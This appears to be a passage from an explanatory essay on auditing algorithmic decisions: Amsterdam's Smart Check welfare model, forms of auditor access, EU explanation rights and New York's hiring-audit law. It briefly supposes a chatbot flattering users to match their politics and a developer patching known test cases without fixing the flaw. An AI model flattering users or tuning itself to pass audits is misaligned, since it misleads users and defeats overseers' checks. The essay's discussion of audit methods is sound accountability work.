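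The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. In training, it weighted some past cases more heavily than others to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. Applicants with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and this gap nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

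From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also did not achieve its main purpose, because investigations increased and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use.

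Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the decline. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had previously flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the alert threshold was probably too low for real use. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

Anyone could read how Smart Check turned its 15 inputs into a score, but its error rates for each group also depended on who applied. The corrected model looked fair on one set of applicants and unfair on the next, though some of that change may have been chance, as the pilot lasted only three months. The city found the problem by counting errors after the model went live, and would have kept using the model if it had stopped at the first set of tests.

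### What different kinds of access can establish

The auditor's access to a system limits which of these tests are possible.

| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Whether the stated reasons include a protected attribute or an obvious proxy | Whether the explanations match the model, and how groups fare overall |
| Permission to query the model | Whether changing a fact changes the output, and whether explanations predict such changes | How many real people a bias affects, and whether the outputs are right |
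| Logs of real decisions, with groups and outcomes | Gaps in selection and errors, including those that staff add or remove | What causes the gaps, and how the model would treat other cases |
| The model, its training data and its documentation | What the model predicts, how it uses its inputs, and whether retraining would reduce a gap | What happens to people in practice, unless the auditor also has the logs |

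*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a model is not enough for a thorough audit. No finite number of queries can prove that a complex model has no flaws, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

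Access to the model's internals can provide stronger evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could determine from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two groups differently. An auditor could similarly test whether a classifier can detect an applicant's race from a model's internal activity as it processes résumés. Failure to detect it would not be conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

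*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access to a model the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the specific system, work for any type of model, and let an auditor test cases that have not yet occurred. They also carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with Casper's argument because the minimum may not be enough. On either view, an audit based only on explanations is inadequate.

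Access to the health-care tool's weights would not, by itself, have exposed its bias, because weights don't record whether cost is a fair measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause using the scores, the inputs, the prediction target and the patients' health records, and had no contact with the manufacturer until their analysis was complete. Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with large AI systems that can fail in unexpected ways, but for a tool with 15 inputs, an auditor may learn more from a year of logged decisions than from the model itself.

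Owners often object that such access would expose trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the owner's premises or run approved analyses remotely. Another option is for auditors to develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, and for the owner to run those tests on the real ones. Amsterdam's arrangement was similar, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An owner with something to hide could return false numbers, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the records itself.

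### The right to contest a decision

European law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for this case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

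Sending the customer the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue.

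Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit or welfare benefits. The organisation making the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and *Right to explanation* argues that the GDPR leaves it limited scope. It may matter most when a human makes the final decision, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, so its practical effect is harder to predict.

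These rights help a person find a wrong income figure or challenge a bad reason. They don't provide the data for an outcome test, because an explanation of one customer's score doesn't show how often the company rejects other customers from the same group. A Black patient who used such a right to question the health-care tool could have received a complete and truthful answer without discovering the bias.

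### Mandatory bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law's core duties do not include explaining a rejection. A rejected woman may therefore be able to read that a tool selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men without learning why it rejected her.

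The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. They don't compare error rates, so they cannot show whether the tool wrongly rejected qualified people. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

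Many employers publish no audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. This doesn't prove widespread law-breaking, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation for which *Null Compliance* (2024) coined the term in its title.

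New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including training for its staff and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

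The law remains in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still compare selection rates unless the city also changes what they measure. The health-care tool would have passed such an audit because it selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients.
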